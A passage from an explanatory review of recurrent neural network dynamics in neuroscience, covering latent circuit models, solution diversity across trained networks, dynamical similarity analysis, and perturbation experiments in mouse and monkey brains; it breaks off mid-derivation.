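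Low-rank connections can also be hard to detect from activity. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025) found in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* that noise arriving in many dimensions can make the activity of such networks high-dimensional. Conversely, a full-rank matrix may act much like a low-rank one. Cortical neurons connect with only a small fraction of the others, and Herbert and Ostojic (2022) note in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* that randomly deleting connections gives a low-rank matrix full rank. Its eigenvalues then form a continuous cloud with a few isolated values outside it.

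Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic conjecture that the low-dimensional part of a network's connections determines its dynamics and computations in general. Any matrix has a low-rank approximation, but they acknowledge that it is unclear when a network with the approximate connections would perform the same computation. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) write in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* that it is still not fully understood how much structure recurrent connections contain relative to disorder.

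### Reducing a network to a circuit of eight nodes

Langdon and Engel developed a method that looks for a small circuit inside a large network without requiring the whole connection matrix to have low rank. Their latent circuit model describes the firing rates y of N neurons through the activity x of a few nodes:

y = Q x

dx/dt = −x + f(w x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

The function f sets negative values to zero. The matrix w contains the connections among the nodes, u contains the task's inputs, and z is the behavioural output. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity across all neurons that corresponds to one node. These patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The fitting procedure adjusts all the matrices together to reduce both the mismatch between Qx and the recorded activity and the mismatch between z and the correct output. The nodes therefore have to reproduce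 the activity and perform the task through their own interactions.

Langdon and Engel tried the method on a version of the motion-and-colour task. They trained a network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, and fitted an eight-node circuit to it, with two nodes each for the contexts, directions of motion, colours and choices. On test data, the circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the units' activity.

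Its connections were easy to interpret. The nodes for rightward motion and red excited the node for a right choice, and the nodes for leftward motion and green excited the node for a left choice. Each context node inhibited the sensory nodes that were irrelevant in that context. In the motion context, for example, the context node suppressed the colour nodes, so colour had little influence on the choice. Researchers had proposed hand-designed circuits of this kind long before.

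A good fit doesn't prove that the large network works this way, because the fit used only its activity. But if the model is right, the connection matrix W of the large network should satisfy

Qᵀ W Q = w

at least approximately. Langdon and Engel calculated the left-hand side, together with the corresponding matrices for inputs and outputs, and found a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted circuit's connections.

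They then changed the circuit's connection from node j to node i by δ by adding δ qᵢqⱼᵀ to W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the columns of Q for those nodes. Because the columns are orthonormal, this rank-one change alters only that connection in QᵀWQ. In the full network, it slightly changes many connections at once.

The circuit predicts that if the motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes less, colour will start to affect choices in the motion context. The corresponding change to the 50-unit network had this effect. When Langdon and Engel weakened the connection from the red node to the right-choice node, the network chose right less often in the colour context, also as predicted. These results are much stronger evidence than the fit because they show that the pattern of connections contributes to the behaviour.

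They repeated the analysis on 200 networks that started from different random weights. For each network, they fitted 100 circuits and kept the ten best, whose connections were almost the same (average correlation 0.98). The circuits from different networks formed three clusters, all with inhibition from the context nodes, but in two clusters the inhibition was lopsided. In those two, irrelevant motion shifted towards one direction instead of disappearing, and an opposite bias in the relevant evidence compensated for this shift.

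Langdon and Engel tested whether any circuit able to perform the task would resemble the one they had fitted. They shuffled the network's responses among trial types and fitted circuits to the shuffled data. These circuits performed the task nearly as well, but their connections varied more and differed from the original ones, so the network's activity had constrained the original result.

### How inhibition can look like a selection vector

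The 2013 study found a selection vector in a trained network that apparently did not suppress irrelevant evidence. Langdon and Engel also found selection vectors in their 200 networks, and concluded that the selection vector is a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit.

A circuit with one sensory node and one choice node illustrates how both descriptions can apply. Let the sensory node's response have slope g, which is 1 when the evidence is relevant and 0 when the context node silences it. If a is the sensory node's activation and c is the accumulated choice, then

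da/dt = −a + u

dc/dt = g a

The selection vector is (g, 1), so context changes the selection vector and leaves the input alone. If we instead use the sensory node's firing rate r = g a, the equations become

dr/dt = −r + g u

dc/dt = r

Now the selection vector is always (1, 1), and context changes the input. A pulse of evidence moves c by g in either case. Whether we say that context changes the selection vector or the input depends on whether we describe activations, as Mante and colleagues did, or firing rates, but the circuit is the same.

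This reconciles the two accounts for trained networks, but not for the brain. Electrodes record firing rates, and a silenced node has a rate of zero. Mante and colleagues found the irrelevant evidence in the prefrontal cortex at nearly full strength, so if the cortex used this circuit, that evidence must have been in patterns of activity outside the silenced nodes.

### Two readings of the same monkey recordings

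Langdon and Engel fitted the eight-node model to those recordings, using 483 units from monkey A and 323 from monkey F. Along the model's motion and colour axes, irrelevant evidence was significantly weaker than relevant evidence in both animals. The fitted connections again included inhibition from each context node to the irrelevant sensory nodes.

They attribute the difference from the earlier result to how each method chooses its axes. Targeted dimensionality reduction finds directions in which activity varies with motion or colour, without testing whether activity in those directions influences anything else. Suppose that relevant motion of strength s changes two firing rates by (s, s) and irrelevant motion changes them by (s, 0). Along the axis (1, 0), motion looks equally strong in both contexts, while along (0, 1) irrelevant motion disappears. A regression that pools the contexts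 gives the average direction, (1, 0.5), along which irrelevant motion is only a third weaker. All three descriptions are accurate, but the choice may depend only on the second firing rate.

To test this explanation, Langdon and Engel refitted the model with all connections among the nodes set to zero. The new axes showed much less suppression, in line with the earlier studies. Langdon and Engel also went back to an artificial network that they knew used inhibition and trained a linear decoder to read the motion from its activity. Irrelevant motion appeared at full strength along the decoder's axis. Stimulating the network along this axis hardly changed its choices, but equally strong stimulation along the latent circuit's motion axis did. A network may therefore still suppress irrelevant evidence even when its activity contains a clear signal of that evidence.

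It is less certain that the monkeys' brains use the fitted circuit. Within the eight-dimensional subspace found by fitting, the model matched the neural responses well (r² of 0.88 for monkey A and 0.76 for monkey F). But this subspace contained only 11% and 7% of the total variance in those responses, whereas eight dimensions captured nearly all the variance in the trained network's responses. The fitting procedure had to balance the variance captured against the circuit's performance on the task. Langdon and Engel chose the balance by searching a range of settings, and nearby settings gave similar results.

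Each method's assumptions also favour its result. The regression assumes one fixed axis per variable and no interactions between variables. The latent circuit assumes that a few nodes with preassigned roles perform the whole task. Such a circuit has few ways to ignore evidence other than inhibiting the nodes that carry it, so the fit may favour directions in which irrelevant evidence is weak. The shuffling control shows that the recordings constrain the connections, but not that the method would detect a different mechanism. Fitting the latent circuit to the networks that Pagan and colleagues engineered, whose mechanisms are known, would test this. Training the artificial networks also penalised high firing rates, which may itself lead a network to silence activity that the task doesn't require.

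Langdon and Engel could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons, so they looked at errors. If a monkey chooses wrongly because suppression has failed, irrelevant evidence should be stronger on error trials. They found that it was stronger in both animals and both contexts, using trials in which motion and colour favoured different targets. This links the model's axes to behaviour, but only as a correlation. A lapse in some other process could both weaken the suppression and cause the error.

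The suppression also resembles that in the linear model of Soldado-Magraner and colleagues where context weakens the irrelevant inputs, but their model where context leaves the inputs unchanged fitted these recordings equally well. We therefore can't tell from a subspace with suppressed evidence whether connections within the prefrontal cortex suppress the evidence or whether it arrives there already weakened.

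## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same dynamics?

Comparing a brain with a trained network is informative only if the network's solution isn't an accident of its architecture or training. Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain that if a property of the dynamics appears in every network that performs a task, the task probably requires it, so we should expect it in a brain that performs the task. If the property varies with architecture, finding it in a brain may be a clue to how the brain's circuit is built. A property that varies with the random initial weights is harder to use, because a researcher who trained only one network can't tell whether a match with the brain is luck.

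### Similar fixed points in different architectures

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: storing three bits, producing a sine wave at a frequency set by an input, and adding up one of two noisy inputs depending on context. They used the plain RNN and three gated architectures (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), each with two kinds of response curve, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts.

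They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity. Their main measure, SVCCA, keeps the principal components that explain about 95% of each network's variance, then finds weighted sums of one network's components that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and by response curve. A trained network could even score as more similar to an untrained one than to a trained one with a different response curve. A high score between a network and a brain is therefore weak evidence that they compute in the same way.

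The researchers compared the layout of fixed points in the memory task by starting each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recording where it ended up. The results form a table of probabilities, with one row for each starting point. For the one-bit memory from the first section, with the fixed points listed as lower attractor, saddle and upper attractor, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, 0, 1). Any network with two attractors and a saddle between them gives roughly the same table, wherever the points lie and however the trajectories curve. The architectures no longer formed separate clusters when the researchers compared networks by these tables.

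The other tasks gave similar results. In the sine-wave networks, each input produced one fixed point, with a slightly unstable rotation close to the required frequency. In the context task, all the architectures had approximate line attractors, although their layout varied with the response curve. The plain RNNs accumulated evidence along a single direction, as in the network of Mante and colleagues, while the gated networks spread the total over many slow directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard this as essentially the same strategy. That is reasonable as a description of what the networks accumulate, but predicting the effect of a particular perturbation would require treating the two cases differently.

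The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers excluded the fewer than 10% that had an unusual number. The excluded networks are the most likely to have a different solution. The memory task also allows little variety in the attractors, though the saddles can differ, as they did in Sussillo and Barak's network.

### Motifs shared between tasks

The same dynamics can also recur within one network that performs several tasks. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 20 related tasks and found clusters of units whose removal impaired only tasks that shared a particular computation. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, tried to explain this using networks trained on 15 such tasks. An input identified the current task. Because all inputs stayed constant,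 apart from noise, within each period of a trial, each period had its own flow field and fixed points.

Driscoll and colleagues define a dynamical motif as the dynamics around a set of fixed points that implement a computation for a given input. One example is a ring attractor that holds a direction in memory. To find out whether two tasks share a motif, they changed the input gradually from u₁, its value in one task, to u₂, its value in the other:

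u = (1 − α) u₁ + α u₂

They increased α from 0 to 1 in small steps and searched for fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and kept its stability, they counted the motif as shared.

Suppose u is −1 in one task and 1 in the other, and we increase it gradually from −1 to 1. In the system dx/dt = u − x, the fixed point moves smoothly from −1 to 1, so the two tasks share that fixed point. In dx/dt = x − x³ + u, the state starts at a fixed point near −1.32, which vanishes when u passes about 0.38. The state then jumps to another fixed point near 1.15.

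However, a jump doesn't prove that the motifs are separate. If a second input could change the coefficient of x from 1 to −1, we could make that change, raise u, and then restore the coefficient. The fixed point would move smoothly between the same two endpoints. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that other paths might reveal such connections, so their method is better at showing that a motif is shared than at showing that it isn't.

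Two of the tasks required the network to remember a direction and then respond, in the same direction in one task ("pro") and in the opposite direction in the other ("anti"). While the stimulus was on, an unstable fixed point lay between two stable ones. The task input moved the unstable point, so the state went to a different stable point in each task. After that, both tasks used the same ring attractor. The ring lay in output-null dimensions during the delay and rotated into output-potent ones when the network had to respond. Tasks also shared dynamics in networks nearly ten times larger and without noise, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. But the exact arrangement of the fixed points differed between networks.

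When units could only have positive activity, separate clusters of units implemented different motifs. Setting the output of one cluster to zero reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points for the stimulus period hardly moved, but the ring no longer rotated properly into the output-potent dimensions. Removing a cluster involved in "anti" responses left the fixed points for a "pro" task almost unchanged. These results link the motifs to behaviour, although the boundaries between clusters were somewhat arbitrary. Similar groupings of tasks appeared in networks with S-shaped response curves that allowed negative activity, but these groupings didn't correspond to separate sets of units.

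Motifs also made later learning faster. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some tasks, froze their connections, and then trained only the weights of a new input that signaled the remembered "anti" task. Networks that had already learned two tasks, one with an "anti" response and one with a remembered direction, learned the new task about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned an "anti" task were slower and less reliable, and those with no earlier training were much slower or failed. The method worked less well than ordinary training for two tasks with unusual dynamics, in which the network had to judge whether stimuli matched.

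Driscoll and colleagues suggest that networks share motifs because the tasks share parts, though gradient training may also contribute. None of their tasks required a limit cycle, and they caution that fixed points may be a poor guide to tasks with complex patterns or constantly changing inputs.

### Tasks with several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety, even with two units. Their small network obeys

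dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x)

The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) when t = 10. Training adjusts the four entries of W. Among 10,000 networks with random initial weights, some had a stable fixed point near the target and others had a limit cycle that passed close to it. In a third group, the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

A linear version shows how separate solutions can arise. If we replace tanh(x) with x and give W the rows (1, −ω) and (ω, 1), the state rotates around the origin at speed ω. It reaches the target on time after a quarter turn, with ω ≈ 0.157, or after one and a quarter turns, with ω ≈ 0.785. At speeds in between, it misses the target. Gradient descent on ω could therefore end at either solution, depending on where it started. Turner and colleagues found that some solutions of the nonlinear network were separated like these, while others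 lay on a continuous surface. Even on that surface, the type of dynamics could change from one solution to the next.

They then trained 400 plain RNNs on each of three tasks that neuroscientists use with animals. In one task, two pulses marked out an interval of 20 to 50 time steps, and the network had to respond after the same interval had passed again. Some networks used separate paths through state space for measuring the interval and reproducing it. Others used the same path for both, like a countdown. If the countdown starts at 50 and the second pulse arrives after 30 steps, 20 are left, so the pulse has to move the state back to the point where 30 are left.

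The two solutions give the same output during training but can give different outputs on an unusual trial. If the second pulse comes too late, the countdown reaches zero and the network responds before the pulse. In another task, networks had to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the first size at slow points, while others stored it in limit cycles, even though the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle. The output of a network that used limit cycles began to oscillate when the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training.

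Turner and colleagues summarised each network as a graph of the regions its state visits and the inputs that move it between them. The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few different graphs, and a network's activity on ordinary trials partly predicted which graph it had. Turner and colleagues say their results are only superficially opposite to those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, and attribute the difference to the choice of tasks and the use of unexpected inputs.

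Other studies find that networks trained on the same task can reach different solutions. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that phase codes, which carry information in the timing of an oscillation, emerged in only some training runs. In the rhythm-switching networks of Yamaguti and Nakamura, the neurons that produced the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the other neurons in most runs, but other parts of the solution varied.

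Networks trained on the same task can also behave differently on it. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks with different random initial weights to make decisions using more than one sense. The networks varied widely in accuracy, bias and speed, much as mice do. Fast networks had more units that responded to the choice or to a mixture of variables, and accurate ones had relatively few choice units. Signals from outside a network could shift it from one strategy to another, so networks can behave differently even when their connections are the same.

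### Comparing dynamics without finding fixed points

Counting fixed points is awkward when networks have different numbers of them, and impossible when only recordings are available. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare dynamics directly from activity. It aims to measure how close two systems are to being conjugate. Two systems are conjugate if we can relabel the states of one, continuously and reversibly, so that its trajectories become those of the other. The steps are:

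1. Record each network's activity, and join the state at each moment to the states at a number of earlier moments.
2. Reduce these longer lists to a chosen number of dimensions, the same for both networks.
3. For each network, fit a matrix A that predicts the next point from the current one.
4. Rotate or reflect one matrix to match the other as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

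The distance is

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Adding earlier states helps because a linear rule can then describe more of the dynamics. If we record only one unit of a rotating pair, its present activity doesn't determine what comes next, because it passes through the same value on the way up and on the way down. But its next value is 2 cos(ω) times its present value, minus its previous value, where ω is the angle of rotation per step. For nonlinear systems, a linear rule may need infinitely many such measurements, so in practice DSA uses an approximation.

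Ostrow and colleagues tested dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) on 240 networks that stored three bits. Comparing the shapes of the networks' activity separated the architectures, whereas DSA distances were close to zero and revealed almost nothing about architecture. They also compared three kinds of decision network, with two attractors, a line attractor or a single stable fixed point. They chose inputs that made the networks' average trajectories indistinguishable, but DSA could still distinguish the three kinds almost perfectly from single trials, in which noise pushed the state off its average path.

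Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object that rotations and reflections are the wrong set of transformations. For example, if a step rule's matrix has rows (0.1, 3) and (0, 0.1), measuring the second variable in units one tenth as large changes the rows to (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 0.1). The system is the same, but no rotation or reflection brings the distance between the two matrices below 2.7. DSA rescales the data before fitting, which can remove a stretch like this one, but a nonlinear relabelling can still make equivalent systems look different. Different systems can also look equivalent, because some have matching linear descriptions even though no relabelling connects them.

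Godara and colleagues propose considering only the transformations that come from an actual relabelling of states. Their method identified equivalent systems that DSA missed, but they had given it a family of relabellings that included the correct one. Nobody knows which family to try when comparing a brain with a trained network.

DSA also ignores inputs. *InputDSA* points out that two similar systems may look different if different inputs drive them, and proposes separating the effects of inputs from the recurrent dynamics. The scale of DSA distances depends on the number of earlier states and dimensions, so distances from different studies aren't directly comparable.

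### What makes solutions more alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) used DSA to find out what makes solutions more or less diverse. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two pulses, producing sine waves and keeping track of a position from movements. For each condition, they compared 50 networks that started from different random weights.

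They measured diversity at three levels. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distances between networks. For weights, they compared connection matrices after renumbering the units to match as closely as possible. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when trials or delays were twice as long as in training. Four changes had these effects on diversity:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
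|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Less diverse | More diverse | Less diverse |
| Stronger feature learning | Less diverse | More diverse | More diverse |
| Larger network | Less diverse | Less diverse | Less diverse |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank connections | Less diverse | Less diverse | Less diverse |

Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal activity rather than reusing the patterns its random initial weights already produce. Networks that reuse those patterns keep more of their initial differences, so stronger feature learning makes their dynamics more alike. It also moves their weights further from their different starting points, which leaves the weights further apart. Huang and colleagues suspect that strong feature learning also makes networks overfit the training trials, which would explain why their behaviour on longer trials varies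 more.

Larger networks normally do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics more diverse, so Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning roughly constant when they varied network size. Without this control, training larger networks may not make their solutions more similar.

They made tasks more complex by adding independent channels, lengthening a delay or requiring an extra output. For example, networks in the comparison task that also had to report the size of the difference between the pulses developed additional line attractors, and their dynamics became more alike. This is consistent with the difference between the earlier studies. The three-bit task constrains every output throughout a long trial, which rules out many solutions, while the two-unit task constrains the output at only one moment and leaves the rest of the trajectory free.

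Networks can become less diverse without converging on a single solution. Huang and colleagues compared two halves of the same network's activity and found DSA distances that were on average about a tenth of those between networks, so the differences between networks were real. This held even for the bit-storing task, where other studies had found that networks share the same layout of fixed points. The average distance can also fall while a minority of networks keep a different mechanism. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct kinds of solution to future work.

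Pagan and colleagues showed that gradient descent, which trained all these networks, finds only a limited subset of the possible solutions to the context task. Agreement among trained networks is therefore good evidence about which solutions such training favours for a given task, but weaker evidence about what a brain must do. Brains may also have similar dynamics for reasons other than the task. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports that motor cortex dynamics are similar in different monkeys, and in different mice, when they perform similar movements. It attributes this to constraints on neural circuits that members of a species share, which randomly initialised networks don't have.

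## How are claims about dynamics tested in living brains?

Trained networks show which dynamics can perform a task. To test whether a brain uses them, experimenters can push its population state off the usual path and record where it goes next. A tuning curve doesn't predict the result, because it doesn't specify what happens after a neuron is forced to fire at an abnormal rate.

In the one-bit memory from the first section, the state returned after a small push, but a push across the border flipped the bit. If such a bit stores an animal's choice between two movements, the attractor hypothesis predicts that the animal will still make the correct movement after a small push but make the wrong one after a push across the border.

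Other explanations of persistent activity lead to different predictions:

| What holds the activity in place | After a small push | After a large push |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate attractors | The state returns | The state may settle at the other attractor, and behaviour changes with it |
| A line attractor | Movement across the line decays, movement along it lasts | The same, as far as the line extends |
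| An input from elsewhere | The state returns | The state returns, unless the push also alters the input |

A return to the original state is therefore weak evidence by itself, since an outside input could also pull the state back.

### A remembered choice in mice

Inagaki and colleagues (2019) looked for both outcomes in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a premotor area in mice. The animals had to remember through a delay which way to move, and neurons in this area stayed active throughout. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares a continuous attractor to flat ground, where a ball stays wherever someone puts it, and two discrete attractors to a pair of valleys.

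The researchers briefly disturbed the area with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. During the delay, the population state moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction of movement. After most disturbances it still reached the original end point, but occasionally it went to the other one, and incorrect movements followed. This is expected if the two end points are attractors, and hard to explain if nothing pulls the state towards either of them.

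Each neuron might also have kept itself active, for example by responding more slowly to its inputs or by firing in longer bursts. To check this, Inagaki and colleagues recorded from inside single neurons and injected current. They found neither a slowing of the cells' internal dynamics nor a change in the number of bursts during the delay, so interactions between neurons are the more likely cause.

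Some of those interactions may take place outside the premotor cortex. If the area forms a loop with other parts of the brain, perturbing it can switch the whole loop from one state to the other. The experiment supports the existence of two attractors in a system that includes this area, but it doesn't establish that the area could hold the memory alone. Because the task had only two answers, the result provides little evidence about how the same neurons would store a quantity with many possible values.

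### Pushing the motor cortex during a reach

In the motor cortex, the dispute is less about where activity settles than about how much of its path the local circuit determines. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, compared three possibilities:

- The circuit is a reservoir that can generate many patterns in many dimensions. Almost any push should then set off complex, long-lasting activity.
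- Only a few dimensions govern how task activity develops. Pushes in those dimensions should have lasting effects, and pushes in all others should fade.
- Inputs from elsewhere force the state along a path. Every push should then fade quickly.

Recordings of normal reaches can't show whether the circuit itself limits activity to a few dimensions, because a simple task can make activity look low-dimensional even in a circuit capable of many more.

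The researchers made excitatory neurons sensitive to light in two monkeys, then delivered 200-millisecond light pulses at five different times in a reaching task. They recorded between 205 and 246 neurons at each of four sites. The pulses strongly changed firing rates up to 2 millimetres away. At their peak, they displaced the population state by more than the largest distance between any two states on its normal trajectories. The reaches didn't change, although the monkeys reacted slightly more slowly when a pulse to the premotor cortex coincided with the go cue. The displacement faded rapidly once the light went off, which is evidence against the circuit acting as a reservoir.

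The fast decay was also surprising because much of the displacement lay in the 16 to 18 dimensions where activity varied most during normal reaches. If those dimensions also controlled how activity develops, a push along them should have faded slowly.

A direction of activity can have high variance but no lasting influence, as in a network with one excitatory and one inhibitory group of neurons. Let E and I be the groups' departures from their baseline activity, and suppose that at each step both take the new value 3E − 3I. Raising only the excitatory group's activity by 1 puts the state (E, I) at (1, 0). One step later the state is (3, 3), and after another it is (0, 0), because excitation and inhibition cancel. A method that ranks directions by variance will find the joint rise of both groups because it is large, even though it disappears one step later.

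O'Shea and colleagues built a larger version with 1,500 to 2,500 units, each purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. They chose a random subspace with one dimension for every 100 units, and required activity in it to evolve without influence from the rest of the network. They then fitted the network to reaches without stimulation. When they simulated the light by exciting random sets of excitatory units, the network reproduced the large displacement and its rapid decay. A random push has an expected component in that subspace of only √(1/100), or a tenth, of its length.

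These results did not rule out the third possibility, that inputs determine the path. To test it, the researchers needed a perturbation that reached the influential dimensions, so they used electrical stimulation, which can change movements, in 21 sessions with two other monkeys. In some sessions, mainly those with the electrode in the primary motor cortex, stimulation during a reach visibly deflected the hand.

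Electrical stimulation, like light, shifted the population state by roughly the same amount for each reach. In many sessions, it also drew the states for different reaches closer together. Suppose two reaches have states at −1 and +1 along some axis. Adding 3 to both moves them to 2 and 4 and preserves the difference between them. Halving their distances from zero moves them to −0.5 and +0.5, which removes three quarters of the variance between reaches. The contraction therefore disturbs the information that distinguishes reaches, and it lasted for hundreds of milliseconds after the current stopped.

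Across 12 sessions in the primary motor cortex, 11 of them with electrical stimulation, contraction explained 63% of the variance in how much the hand's velocity changed. The total size of the displacement didn't predict this change. In the premotor cortex, the relation between contraction and velocity change was weaker and not statistically significant.

The network fitted to ordinary reaches also predicted how the contracted states would evolve over the next 200 milliseconds. In most sessions its predictions correlated strongly with the recordings, and they were better than those of a version with the same decay times but scrambled directions. The same rule therefore seems to govern states well away from the normal paths, as the second possibility requires.

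This is good evidence against inputs that rigidly impose a path, but weaker evidence that the motor cortex alone implements the rule. Electrical current also excites axons, which may carry its effects to connected areas, and the motor cortex depends on input from the thalamus. A disturbed loop between areas could also recover slowly. The researchers also could not aim the current at a chosen dimension, so they inferred from the contraction that the current had reached the influential dimensions.

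### An aggressive state in the hypothalamus

Aggression is a clear example of neurons' tuning conflicting with their causal effects. In one part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that controls innate behaviours, stimulating a particular group of neurons makes male mice attack, and silencing them blocks natural aggression. But few of these neurons fire specifically during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) asked in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* whether the population carries a signal that single neurons don't reveal.

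The researchers used recordings from six mice that met male or female intruders. Calcium imaging had tracked the neurons' activity through a fluorescent protein. Without using any behaviour labels, the researchers fitted a model that reduces this activity to seven or eight dimensions, divides the resulting state space into three or four regions, and uses a separate linear system in each.

In the region where attacks were most likely, activity along one dimension decayed with a time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than along the others. Without fresh input, a signal with a time constant of 100 seconds would lose about 5% of its strength during a typical five-second attack and about 95% over five minutes, the average length of an encounter with a male. The line attractor is therefore a good approximation for single attacks and the pauses between them, but not for a whole encounter.

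Position along this dimension rose as the fight escalated. On a scale normalised for each mouse, it averaged 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. Thresholding this position separated sniffing from the two aggressive behaviours with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean no missed periods and no false alarms. It separated mounting from attack less well, with a score of 0.74. The dimension accounted for 19.5% of the variance in neural activity, and about a fifth of the neurons contributed to it. The direction obtained by training a decoder to tell attack from sniffing accounted for only 0.3% of the variance.

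The same analysis found no line attractor in a neighbouring area during mating. Neurons there had fast dynamics and were tuned to specific actions. This contrast makes it less likely that the method produces line attractors from any recording of social behaviour.

A lingering smell or a slow change in arousal might still have sustained the activity from outside the network. Nair and colleagues used the distance between the mice and the direction the resident faced as stand-ins for sensory input, and they found the slow dimension whether or not the model included these variables. This result doesn't rule out inputs they didn't measure, so testing the claim required a perturbation experiment.

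In 2024, Vinograd and colleagues tested these dynamics by stimulating neurons in mice that were watching other mice fight. The observers' heads were held still, which let the researchers image neurons and aim light at selected cells. They found that neural activity changed slowly along a line of possible states. When they stimulated cells that contributed to this slow dimension, the activity persisted after each pulse and successive pulses added up. When they pushed the state off the line, it quickly relaxed back. An integrator should respond in both of these ways. However, because the mice were only observing, the experiment showed how stimulation affected neural activity, not whether it affected attacks.

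The networks in earlier sections sustained their activity through recurrent connections, but slow chemical signals could also make activity persist. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues edited genes in these neurons to disrupt their receptors for neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals. They concluded from calcium imaging that this signalling is necessary for the line attractor. A model with only fast connections could therefore have the right flow field but the wrong biological mechanism.

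*The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that approximate line attractors encode the intensity and duration of internal states more generally, including those that accompany mating and defence against predators. The causal evidence described here concerns aggression, so testing the wider claim requires perturbing neural activity during other states too.

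### Asking monkeys to run their activity backwards

An experimenter can also ask an animal to move the population state itself, rather than pushing the state directly. If a circuit has its own flow field, some paths should be much harder to produce than others. Suppose the state rotates anticlockwise around a circle at speed v. At the top of the circle, the flow carries it left. To travel the same path backwards at the same speed, the state has to move right at v, so an input must both cancel the flow and supply the reverse motion, a total push of 2v. If inputs alone determined the state, both directions would be equally easy.

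Experimenters can use a brain-computer interface to challenge an animal to change the time course of its neural activity, because requiring a certain cursor path also requires a certain path through neural state space. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby, Degenhart and Grigsby (2025) challenged monkeys to violate the natural time courses of activity in their motor cortex, including by producing them in reverse, but the monkeys could not do so.

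In ordinary recordings, neural activity might follow similar paths on every trial merely because the animal has no reason to vary them. The monkeys in this experiment did have a reason, and the paths persisted. The usual sequences of activity therefore reflect a constraint and not just a habit of the task.

The source of the constraint is less clear. It could be the connections within the motor cortex or limits on the inputs that other areas can send. A failure to reverse activity also doesn't identify a fixed point or any other particular structure, since many flow fields run in one direction. The constraint may also weaken with practice. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), a commentary on the work, describes the finding as showing that these dynamics cannot change rapidly, which leaves slower learning possible.

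### Dynamics inferred from recordings

Most recordings come without perturbations of this kind. Researchers then fit a recurrent network to the data and analyse the fitted network in place of the brain. In the simplest version, they assign one unit to each recorded neuron and run the network from an initial state. They then add up the squared differences between model and data over all neurons and moments:

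L = Σᵢ Σₜ (rᵢ(t) − r̂ᵢ(t))²

Here r is the recorded activity and r̂ is the network's activity. An algorithm works backwards through the time steps to find how each connection affects L, adjusts the connections to reduce L, and repeats. Researchers can then search the trained network for fixed points, as in any other network.

Jamkhandi and colleagues add a second network to this procedure in JEDI. The second network generates the recurrent connections for each trial from a short list of numbers that describes the trial. Training adjusts both the list and the second network, so the dynamics can differ between trials while keeping their common features.

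Such a fit may mistake the effect of external input for recurrent dynamics, as a test on artificial data illustrates. Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a network of 200 units with sine waves at frequencies from 1 to 10 Hz, keeping its connections the same throughout, then fitted JEDI to its activity. As the frequency rose, the eigenvalues of the fitted connections spread further along the imaginary axis, which corresponds to faster rotation. The researchers count this as a success because the eigenvalues matched the rhythm in the data. However, JEDI's equation has no term for external input, so the fit could reproduce the rhythm only through recurrent connections.

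The same caution applies to its results for monkeys' motor cortex. During movement, the fitted eigenvalues clustered near the boundary between decay and growth. Neural trajectories ended at stable fixed points, grouped by reach direction. Jamkhandi and colleagues interpret this as activity travelling towards attractors, but an input that brings activity to rest at the end of each reach could produce the same fit.

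Unrecorded neurons cause a related problem. A recording usually covers a small fraction of a circuit, and the fitted network has to explain the recorded part with whatever units it has. It can then contain an attractor that the circuit lacks. Suppose 20 hidden neurons form a chain in which each excites the next:

dx₁/dt = −x₁

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + xₖ₋₁

Each neuron's activity decays with a time constant of 1, and no loop sustains it. One recorded neuron, z, receives the sum of the chain:

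dz/dt = −z + x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀

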